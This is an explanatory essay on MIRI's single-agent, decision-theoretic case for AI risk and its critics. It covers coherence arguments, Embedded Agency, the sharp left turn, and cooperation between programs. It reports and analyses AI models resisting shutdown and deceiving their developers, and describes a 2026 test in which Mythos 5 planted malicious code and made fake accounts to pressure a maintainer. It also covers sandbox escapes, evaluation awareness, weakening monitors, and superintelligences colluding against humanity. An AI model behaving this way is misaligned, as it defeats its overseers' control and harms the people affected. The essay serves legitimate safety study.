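# How MIRI and agent-foundations researchers defend single-agent, decision-theoretic models of AI risk

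## The single-agent model and the problems Embedded Agency finds in it

Researchers who expect advanced AI to be dangerous disagree about the source of the danger. One school, centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, to ask what one very capable system with goals would choose to do. For this school, the central problem is that nobody knows how to give such a system the right goals. Critics such as Eric Drexler, Andrew Critch and Jan Kulveit put at least as much weight on markets, institutions and the interaction of many AIs. In their view, humanity could lose control of its future even if someone solved the problem of giving an AI the right goals.

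MIRI is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's current position that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would most likely cause human extinction. "Agent foundations" is the theoretical research that grew up around MIRI on what it means for a physical system to have beliefs, pursue goals and make choices. "Single-agent" is mostly the critics' label. MIRI's researchers often write about superintelligences in the plural, and they argue separately that such systems would cooperate with one another.

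### Agents, utilities and goals

To model a system as a decision-theoretic agent is to specify its beliefs, its preferences over outcomes, and a rule for choosing actions from the two. The preferences usually take the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o),$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to outcome $o$ if it does $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest total. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers a simple motivation for the rule: a sensible chooser should consider everything an act might bring about, and should give likelier outcomes proportionally more weight.

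In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in which an agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. A stranger offers to take one apple and flip a fair coin, then give the agent an orange on heads or three plums on tails. The trade has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1.75$, compared with 1 for keeping the apple, so the agent trades. Only the relative values matter, so doubling all the utilities would leave every choice the same. The agent also need not have these numbers in its head.

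Two further claims turn this formalism into a theory of AI risk. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In the formula, intelligence shows up in the accuracy of $P$ and in the search over actions, while $U$ is a separate input, so a good $P$ doesn't force a particular $U$. This separation is a feature of the model, and a trained neural network might well learn its picture of the world and its aims together, in ways the formula does not represent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that most goals give a capable agent reason to survive, gain resources and avoid being changed. For example, an agent that wants to prove theorems will prove more of them if it stays switched on and has more computers.

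Together, the two claims lead to the familiar worry that a very capable system could have a goal nobody intended, and would then have reasons to resist correction. Arepo (2026) disputes the second claim in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that its advocates have never defined it clearly enough to yield real predictions, and that on the most charitable reading it has predicted AI behaviour poorly. Arepo also criticises using the idea to explain the 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

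### The coherence argument and its critics

None of this explains why an AI should fit the expected-utility formula. Engineers do not write a utility function into a large language model. Yudkowsky answers that a system that doesn't fit the formula will waste things it wants.

An agent could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and be willing to pay a dollar to swap anything for something it likes better. Suppose it starts with A, and a trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging a dollar each time. The agent accepts every trade and ends up with A again and three dollars less. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function can represent the agent's preferences, since that would require $U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A)$. The agent has also followed what Yudkowsky calls a dominated strategy, one that does strictly worse than some available alternative,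 in this case refusing every trade. His version uses pizza toppings and costs the victim a penny.

A variant of the Allais paradox, an experiment on human choice, introduces probabilities. Most people prefer a certain million dollars to a 90% chance of five million, but prefer a 45% chance of five million to a 50% chance of one million. If getting nothing has zero utility, the first preference requires $U(1\text{m}) > 0.9\,U(5\text{m})$. The second requires $0.5\,U(1\text{m}) < 0.45\,U(5\text{m})$, which simplifies to $U(1\text{m}) < 0.9\,U(5\text{m})$ and contradicts the first.

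Yudkowsky turns these conflicting preferences into a money pump. A switch is set to "certain million", and a coin flip will decide whether the person gets to play. Before the flip, the person has a 50% chance of one million, and pays a penny to move the switch to "90% chance of five million". When the coin lands in their favour, they prefer the certain million again and pay another penny to move the switch back.

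Yudkowsky calls his demonstrations intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and points to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as an actual coherence theorem. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He claims only that if a machine is much smarter than its observers, they will not be able to spot it going in circles, so to them it will look at least approximately like an expected-utility maximiser. The argument does not establish what the machine values, which fits well with orthogonality.

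The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function if an "outcome" can be a whole history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that one can always assign an agent a utility function that ranks the history it actually produced above every other. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that ranks its exact pattern of twitching highest. The victim of the money pump also maximises utility if it wanted to trade in circles. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the everyday example of a traveller who buys a flight out and a flight home. The traveller ends up in the same place with less money, but the airline has not exploited them.

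So the argument works only if we first assume that the agent cares about something like the resulting state of the world. Yudkowsky's essay makes this assumption in its examples. He imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as a fixed budget allows, and shows that the administrator must act as if he put one consistent price on a life, with some leeway because the options come in discrete sizes. Yudkowsky takes the administrator's goal as a premise, but whether an AI would care about outcomes in this way is the point in dispute.

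In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the cited theorems and found none showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, states that an agent can be represented this way if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), but it does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

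Thornley mainly criticizes completeness, the axiom that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose a person has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it to the album, but it probably doesn't. Thornley calls a lack of preference that isn't indifference a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps has no utility function.

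These agents can be money-pumped too. Let A be the egg with the extra dollar, A− the plain egg, and B the album. The agent swaps A for B, having no preference between them, then swaps B for A−, and has lost a dollar. But its preferences didn't require either swap. Thornley proposes that the agent follow a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. He shows that an agent can follow this policy without acting against its preferences if it knows what trades are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. It then avoids every money pump used to argue for completeness, and it is still not an expected-utility maximiser. This result doesn't cover the three-dollar cycle above, because an agent with circular preferences violates Thornley's transitivity assumption.

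After both objections, a defender can still claim that if a system cares about how the world turns out and can use its resources for more than one purpose, then circular preferences make it waste resources, and whatever shapes the system has a reason to remove them.

Training is the obvious example, because a process that scores a system on its results will penalise behaviour that wastes effort going round in circles. Grace similarly describes coherence as a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, concedes that his argument is technically sound and adds that the systems worth modelling as utility maximisers are the ones whose behaviour looks goal-directed. A utility function that only lists everything the twitching robot did doesn't help predict what it will do next.

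This is weaker than a theorem about all intelligent systems, so Bensinger and colleagues' claim that superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented has to rest on what developers build and what training rewards. That basis seems reasonable, since companies train AI agents to complete long tasks, but the claim is then an empirical prediction that could be wrong, and it does not settle whether the resulting preferences will be complete.

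### Embedded Agency

Agent-foundations researchers hold that even if an AI system turns out to be an agent in the full sense, the standard theory does not describe it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, made this case in an illustrated series that began in October 2018 with *Embedded Agents*, and then in a longer paper, *Embedded Agency* (2019).

Embedded Agency starts with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, so she can study and alter herself, and she can be damaged.

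Existing theory describes agents like Alexei. The purest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and gives a program of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so that simpler worlds count for more. It discards the programs that the evidence contradicts and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, although every world it considers is computable. AIXI is in effect bigger than its environment, which is impossible for an agent inside one. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI dualistic, and they sort the difficulties of replacing them into four overlapping problems.

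#### Decision theory

To choose the best action, an agent must compare what would happen under each one. Alexei can do this because the game is a function from button presses to pixels. But Emmy's choice is part of the world she is reasoning about, and if she knows herself well enough, she may know what she will do. Any action she is certain she won't take has probability zero. The usual formula for expected utility conditions on the action being taken, so for such an action it requires dividing zero by zero and is undefined.

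The five-and-ten problem is a severe example of this. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Let $A$ be the amount the agent takes and $U$ the amount it receives, so that $U = A$. The agent knows its own source code and that of its world. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if $A = 5$ then $U = x$, and if $A = 10$ then $U = y$". If it finds one with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, this agent always takes the five, even though its procedure looks sound. Let $P$ be the statement "if $A = 5$ then $U = 5$, and if $A = 10$ then $U = 0$".

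1. Suppose $P$ is provable. The agent will find the proof, see that 5 beats 0, and take the five.
2. In that case $P$ is true. Its first half holds because the agent takes five and gets five. Its second half holds because "$A = 10$" is false, and in logic a conditional with a false "if" part is automatically true.
3. The agent can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself. So it can prove that if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true.
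4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that whenever a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$", it can prove $P$. In symbols, with $\Box$ for "it is provable that", $\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$.
5. So $P$ is provable, the agent finds the proof, and it takes the five.

The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would yield nothing. The proof is valid only because the agent rejects the $10, so more thinking does not help.

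The obvious fixes only partly work. Having the agent search for short proofs first works in this simple world, but in a world that is harder to predict, the shortest proof may again be the spurious one. Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own hardware introduces odd hypotheticals. An agent that always turns left may conclude that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits, and so avoid turning right. Another fix is to make the agent try each action at random now and then, but a random act can have different results from a settled habit. If an interviewer for a security job can read character well, a habitual thief will not be hired, but a guard who steals once, unpredictably, may get away with it.

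That last case is one of many in which other parts of the world predict the agent or resemble it. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with a card game. Alice is equally likely to draw a high or a low card, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If the card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, an average of 50 cents per game. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Alice does better by following the policy she would have chosen before the draw, which is the idea behind updateless decision theory. But this advice presupposes an earlier self who could foresee every situation, which Emmy never had.

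#### Embedded world-models

Bayesian learning starts from a list of hypotheses and gives more weight to those that predict well. If a learner gives hypothesis $h$ an initial weight $\pi(h)$, its total log loss, a standard measure of predictive error, will never exceed that of $h$ by more than $\log(1/\pi(h))$. Most of the stronger guarantees need the true world to be on the list. An agent smaller than the world generally has a list that leaves it out, so its beliefs may oscillate forever and its estimates of hidden causes may be wrong. Even an agent that knew the exact laws of physics could not work out all their consequences, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that probability theory has no standard way to handle uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs.

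The agent's model is also part of the world it represents. *Embedded Agency* compares this to mapping the route of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Games between agents raise the same problem, since two players of rock-paper-scissors cannot both predict each other better than chance and both win. Game theory avoids this by having each player choose each move with probability one third, but it divides the world into agents and everything else, which *Embedded Agency* describes as almost as bad as dualism. A more recent construction, reflective oracles, treats agents like any other part of the world but requires unlimited computing power.

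Critics cannot avoid the gap by replacing the single agent with a population of agents, because each agent still has to model a world that contains the others. A systemic account avoids it only if it works with aggregate trends and leaves out the agents' reasoning.

#### Robust delegation

An agent that improves itself or builds a better successor has to trust something more intelligent than it is. Humans building an AI face the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to royal succession and to keeping an organisation true to its purpose. For an embedded agent, they see no deep difference between building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals stable, because its future self is just another part of the environment.

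Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust its future self. An agent that does so because it trusts whatever its own reasoning will conclude is inconsistent, while one that does so for no reason can put a task off forever, always confident that it will do it later.

The agent must also specify what its successor should want. This is difficult because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish several ways this happens. Picking basketball players by height alone gives a predictably disappointing team because height is only loosely related to skill. Changing a measure may not affect the target if the two are merely correlated, just as carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. A measure may also stop working when pushed to an extreme, and other agents may game it.

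One proposed defence is quantilization, in which the agent chooses at random from the top fraction $f$ of a trusted set of actions instead of taking the best one. If the average error over the trusted set is at most $c$, the expected overestimate is at most $c/f$. Narrowing the choice from the top 10% to the top 1% raises this bound tenfold. A quantilizing agent also has no particular reason to build successors that quantilize. Embedded Agency discusses corrigibility under the same heading. Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let its operators correct it or shut it down, and it conflicts with the incentives that instrumental convergence describes.

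#### Subsystem alignment

The fourth problem is conflict inside the agent. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a sub-agent to make money, and the sub-agent may propose plans that make money but wreck the world. Such conflict can also arise by accident, because anyone who searches a rich enough space of programs for one that performs well may find one that pursues a goal of its own. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a "mesa-optimizer". Their example from nature is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced animals that want many other things.

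A mesa-optimizer that understands its situation could behave well until training ends and then stop. Testing is a poor guard against this. In a toy example, programs of length $L$ are supposed to print 1 forever, and printing a single 0 is a catastrophe. Some of them print 1 for a very long time before printing a 0. The longest such delay grows with $L$ faster than any computable function, and so does the average over all programs of that length, since there are only exponentially many of them. An observer relying on tests alone would have to wait longer than anyone could calculate to be sure. This is a worst case over arbitrary programs, so it is little evidence of how often real training produces a deceptive one.

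The critics' picture of a single unified mind fits these last two problems badly. In both, a collection of parts or a sequence of selves may or may not act as one agent. This partly overlaps with the doubts about utility functions. *Reinforcement learning does not select for reward maximising agents in general* cites John Wentworth's model of agents built from subagents. Such agents naturally have the incomplete preferences that Thornley describes, because a group whose members must all agree before it trades will often have no preference either way. Demski and Garrabrant, though, treat internal conflict as a defect to engineer away, and they say they want a unified system that does not work against itself. They do not extend the analysis to firms or states.

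*Embedded Agency* mentions AI risk as one of the main reasons people work on these puzzles, but explicitly declines to discuss whether safe AI requires solving them. Its concern is that developers will build powerful optimisers while holding mistaken basic concepts of what an optimiser is, not that a real system will fail because it is bad at counterfactuals or takes five dollars when it could take ten. The paper likens this work to science rather than engineering. It does not argue that catastrophe will come from a single agent, so a reader could accept all of it and still think that markets and institutions are the greater danger. For the claim that one capable system is likely to go catastrophically wrong, MIRI relies on other arguments, including the one its president, Nate Soares, calls the sharp left turn.

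## Why capabilities are expected to outrun alignment

Soares's argument adds a reason, missing from the theory of agency, to think that one AI system could determine humanity's future before markets and institutions had much effect on it. He published it in 2022, soon after Yudkowsky made much the same case in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full breadth of human abilities, will kill everyone.

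In that essay, Yudkowsky says he would settle for an AGI that carries out some important superhuman feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thinks the problem can be solved, and that researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future with all the simple methods that turn out to work. He is pessimistic because he expects them to have little room to find those methods by trial and error.

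### The first critical try

The first critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone. Developers can learn from their mistakes until then, but afterward a bad enough mistake would leave no survivors to learn from it. Yudkowsky's examples of dangerous systems include an AI that could get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to mix the ingredients of a molecular machine, and one that could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He thinks humanity would work out alignment within a hundred years if it had unlimited retries.

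Engineers train a system by letting it act, scoring what it does and adjusting it. They can't do this with an action that kills the people doing the scoring, so they must train on safe tasks and hope that the good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Skill has to carry over too. No one can let an AI fail a million times at building nanotechnology, so an AI useful for that job must succeed without that practice. Proponents of this argument therefore expect skill to carry over to dangerous tasks without the good behaviour.

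Yudkowsky expects many faults to appear only in more capable systems, so testing weaker systems first would not reveal them. One such fault is behaving well in order to deceive the developers, which takes a fairly capable system. If we guess, knowing nothing else, that this fault comes halfway through the order in which alignment problems appear, then about half of the problems will first appear in systems that may already be deceiving their developers. A system also has no reason to consider overthrowing its operators until it expects to succeed, and training it on a toy version of that choice may not change what it does when the choice is real. Yudkowsky expects many such problems to appear at about the same time during a rapid gain in capability.

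Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, deny that there is a sharp "before" and "after" in AI's ability to take over the world. They run an AI company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They are responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares make their case to general readers. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut off but could not take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through the same middle range, where people can watch them misbehave and correct them. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw problems and patched them. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, similarly finds that Yudkowsky and Soares give no clear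 reason to expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and AIs too strong to stop.

There can be a first critical try without a sudden jump in capabilities. Even if capabilities grow smoothly, some system will be the first that could win. If it differs only slightly from the last one that couldn't, safety methods that worked on the earlier system will probably work on it too. Yudkowsky's best answer is his point about deception, that a system might abruptly change its behaviour when it notices it could now win, even if its abilities have grown by only a few per cent. The book compares such systems to dragons, which will roast their captors once mature whether they grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and his co-authors object that dragons don't exist, so the comparison isn't evidence about whether slow growth would help.

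### An attractor for reasoning and none for goals

Yudkowsky argues that skill should survive the leap better than good behaviour because the world corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals. If a system wrongly predicts that a bridge will hold, training will adjust whatever produced the prediction. But a wrong goal may lead to the same actions as the intended one in every situation that comes up in training. Both goals then earn the same score, so training does not favour the intended one.

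One assistant might have the goal of helping its users, while another has the goal of getting high ratings from them. The two behave alike as long as users can tell good help from bad, but they behave differently when a pleasing falsehood would earn a higher rating. Human raters also make systematic mistakes, so a system that learns their judgements perfectly also learns those mistakes.

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), uses the same ideas to explain the sharp left turn. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, much as counting apples and counting coins both lead to the same arithmetic. Soares calls good reasoning an attractor well because systems that come near it tend to slide in, wherever they started. But good reasoning doesn't determine what a system aims at, which Soares calls "a free parameter" of the well.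 This parameter is the $U$ in the expected-utility formula, and no comparably strong attractor pulls it towards what people want.

Soares argues that becoming generally capable also weakens a system's alignment. Once a system reasons well about how to achieve its goals, it can see that being shut down would prevent it from achieving them. The habits of obedience that its developers trained into it also get in the way, and he expects the system's reasoning to override those habits.

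Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind. Its researchers train AI systems in video games and simulations and find that the systems readily pursue objectives described in English. They also train the systems to let certain "operator" characters remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral dilemmas, which the systems learn as well as any other question. The researchers conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system makes the sharp left turn. It still doesn't persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, because that training corrected a fault in its beliefs. But the training that made it accept shutdown stops working, and it starts to deceive the researchers when deception is useful. Because the example is fictional, it can't show that a real system would lose one lesson and keep the other.

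Yudkowsky thinks the conflict is worst for corrigibility. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. Developers could offset this by giving shutdown some utility, but the system will resist the switch if they give it too little and try to get someone to press it if they give it too much. MIRI looked for a coherent formula that would avoid both results and did not find one. Yudkowsky compares training a system to accept shutdown anyway with teaching a calculator that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may hold for the sums used in training, but a system that understands arithmetic will probably drop it on new ones.

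Soares borrows a test from Yudkowsky that combines these demands. An AI must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes great capability, making the strawberries as asked shows that the developers can direct the AI, and stopping afterwards shows that it is corrigible or very well aligned.

Some researchers hold that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Byrnes (2025) reviews both sides in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* and traces this view to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope. The argument is that knowing what someone wants is usually easier than bringing it about. For example, Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one, and an AI could learn that preference from him long before anyone had the skill to do it. Pessimists can accept this, because the disagreement is more about motivation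 than knowledge. Soares expects systems to get better at moral questions as they improve, but doubts whether their answers will govern what they do once they have new options.

### Evolution as evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares both use the human species as their main real example of the turn. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants. It gave them hunger and a liking for sex, which served that end well enough in people who could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. Modern humans understand genetic fitness, yet they invented condoms. They became able to reach the Moon while still being motivated by food and sex. Yudkowsky adds that the break came late. Farming alone did not cause it, but technology and contraception later overturned many of the old conditions rapidly and at once.

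Soares also uses the example to answer an objection he raises himself, that before a small team's AI could threaten everyone, some larger actor, such as a state, would surely have a slightly weaker AI that could hold it in check. He answers that humans sharply outpaced every other species, even on measures where animals had a long head start, such as flying speed, altitude and the weight carried. He lists the usual replies: natural selection was not an intelligent designer, humans may not have been so far above the trend, and culture may have been a one-off invention. He doesn't argue further, remarking that disbelief in the hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it.

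This is an awkward place to stop, because the claim that a single system would be decisive depends on it. The human example also fits that claim poorly, because humans surpassed the other animals as a population, not as individuals, over thousands of years of trading, teaching and fighting. Researchers who worry about the interaction of many AIs could cite the same history. The example does support Soares's more general point that a modest difference in minds can produce an enormous difference in power.

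Pope attacks the analogy itself in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second for a 20-year generation, or about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution takes a single step. If culture passes on even one part in 10,000 of this learning to the next generation, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than it could through evolution. On his account, humans took off because almost all learning had previously been lost at death. AI developers already put most of their computing power into one large model and keep what it learns, so they have no similar waste to eliminate.

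He draws a similar conclusion about goals. People today grew up in the modern world and learned their wants there, so he sees them as a fresh training run rather than as ancient humans moved to a new setting. Barnett and his co-authors add that natural selection could only adjust the genome, which holds none of what a person learns in life, whereas AI training directly adjusts every connection in the network. They compare AI training to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, where the child will very likely grow up to condemn it too.

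Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope's account of human progress covers only one of its three ingredients, passing on ideas, which language models can also do. People also judge which ideas hold up and keep building on the ones that do. Mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data from outside. Byrnes expects AI to do all three eventually, and each time it repeats the process, it will face options that its training never covered.

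Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional designer, Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago to leave many descendants. Ev gave them sensible drives, tested them in Africa as it was then, and left. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. Some writers think Ev should be fairly content, since humans still have children and have not died out. Byrnes replies that no one can say what would content a fictional designer, though she would certainly be surprised. AI developers can do better than Ev because they can inspect their systems and supervise them as they run. Byrnes still leans pessimistic because he doubts that people can stay involved once AI can do all three parts alone. But he thinks the transition will probably be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years.

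If Pope has the mechanism right, we can't use the human case to predict how abruptly AI will improve. The analogy would then support only the weaker lesson Byrnes draws from Ev, that a designer who tests her creations in one world may not foresee what they will want in another.

### What would count against the theory

Barnett and his co-authors mainly object that nothing seems to count against the theory. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a system that companies trained to seem friendly. Barnett and his co-authors reply that one could say the same of a colleague who brings cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

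Soares had anticipated the charge in 2022. He said he would not change his mind if language models answered moral questions as well as they answered other questions. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change it, and so might seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he could not specify those levels and hoped to recognise them when he saw them. A full superintelligence that made no such turn would convince him, but too late to be useful. He conceded that sceptics of his model are liable to stay sceptical until it is too late, and called this inconvenient.

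The theory is falsifiable in principle, but Soares gives no threshold at which others could declare it false. Byrnes's version has the same difficulty, since he holds that the turn has not begun and that today's models therefore can't settle the question. The cookie comparison is also weak, because people know a great deal about colleagues in general but very little about minds produced by training.

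### The evidence of 2026

The best measurement of the pace of progress is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it growing over the next year.

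This is an acceleration but not yet a break. Pope had already named AI contributing to AI research as a possible route to very fast progress, and he expected alignment methods mostly to keep working through it. Soares counts self-improvement as only one way the sharp left turn could happen. The finding therefore doesn't prove either of them right, but it does weaken any reassurance that depends on having plenty of time. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

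The critics can point to an improvement in alignment. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, less prone in controlled tests to escape its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. A more capable model behaved better after its developer had seen the problem, as Barnett and his co-authors would predict.

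But the model may have known that it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which an analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse.

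In July 2026, during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, so in this case suspicion of a test made an attack easier to justify. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

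That last result is close to what Soares had in mind when he discounted correct moral answers. But it falls well short of his prediction, because the model was pursuing an assigned task and nothing in the finding points to a lasting goal of its own. The critics can add that the failure was detected, did no real harm and gave researchers something to study. Later failures may be harder to catch, however. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors keep track of AI systems are weakening. The critics also cannot yet show that the improvement in Mythos 5.2 would hold in a situation the model was sure was real, which is the case that matters for the first critical try.

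None of this evidence shows that a single system will pull ahead. If Anthropic doubled its pace while its rivals kept to the old one, its lead would grow each year by a year's worth of progress at the old pace. But METR measured only one company's acceleration, and rivals can use AI in their research too. If several companies' systems reached dangerous levels within months of one another, Soares's argument would be a reason to fear each of them, but the case for treating them as a single opponent would depend on whether they would cooperate.

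## Why many superintelligences are expected to act as one

In item 34 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different utility functions sharing the world with humanity, and predicts that they would cooperate with one another but not with humans. In item 35, he adds that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, even if people try to play them off against each other.

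MIRI's defence depends heavily on these two short items. Several companies are building comparable AIs, so the future may well be multipolar, with no dominant system. If Yudkowsky is right, humanity would still face what amounts to one very capable agent whose goals it does not share. If he is wrong, the outcome depends on how the AIs compete, and a theory of one agent is a poor guide to that competition.

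A group of AIs could become one agent by merging. Two AIs with utility functions $U_1$ and $U_2$ could build a successor that maximises $w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$, with weights that match their bargaining power, and hand it all their resources. The single-agent model would then apply unchanged to the successor. But to merge, each AI must trust the other not to cheat.

### How programs can cooperate

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (the row player's first):

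| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. If they play only once and cannot see into each other's minds, both defect and get 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

Programs can read each other's source code, so one could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would then get 2 each. But this strategy is fragile, since adding a comment to one program's code would make both defect.

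In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2014) studied a sturdier program called FairBot. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Against DefectBot, which always defects, no such proof exists (assuming that the proof system proves only true statements), so FairBot defects and gets 1. For the same reason, FairBot never gets 0 against any opponent.

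Two FairBots seem stuck, since each needs a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, which led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the five dollars, has a better result here. Let $A$ be "the first FairBot cooperates" and $B$ be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. By their construction, $\Box B \to A$ and $\Box A \to B$: each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" yields a proof of each half. So if "$A$ and $B$" is provable, both programs cooperate, which gives $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$.
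3. The proof system can establish step 2 itself by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove $A \wedge B$. Both FairBots find the proof, cooperate and get 2.

These FairBots can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proved that FairBots limited to proofs of $k$ characters still cooperate once $k$ is large enough. The programs need not be identical, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since formalized the theory of such bounded programs so that a computer can check it. How large $k$ must be is still an open problem, according to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026).

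Critch also used FairBot to challenge causal decision theory, under which an agent should consider only the effects of its action. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. The second one's printout can't affect the first, so causal reasoning favours printing "defect". But the first FairBot cooperates only because it has proved that the second will, so the second can't defect while the first cooperates. Logical decision theories account for such connections by having an agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted.

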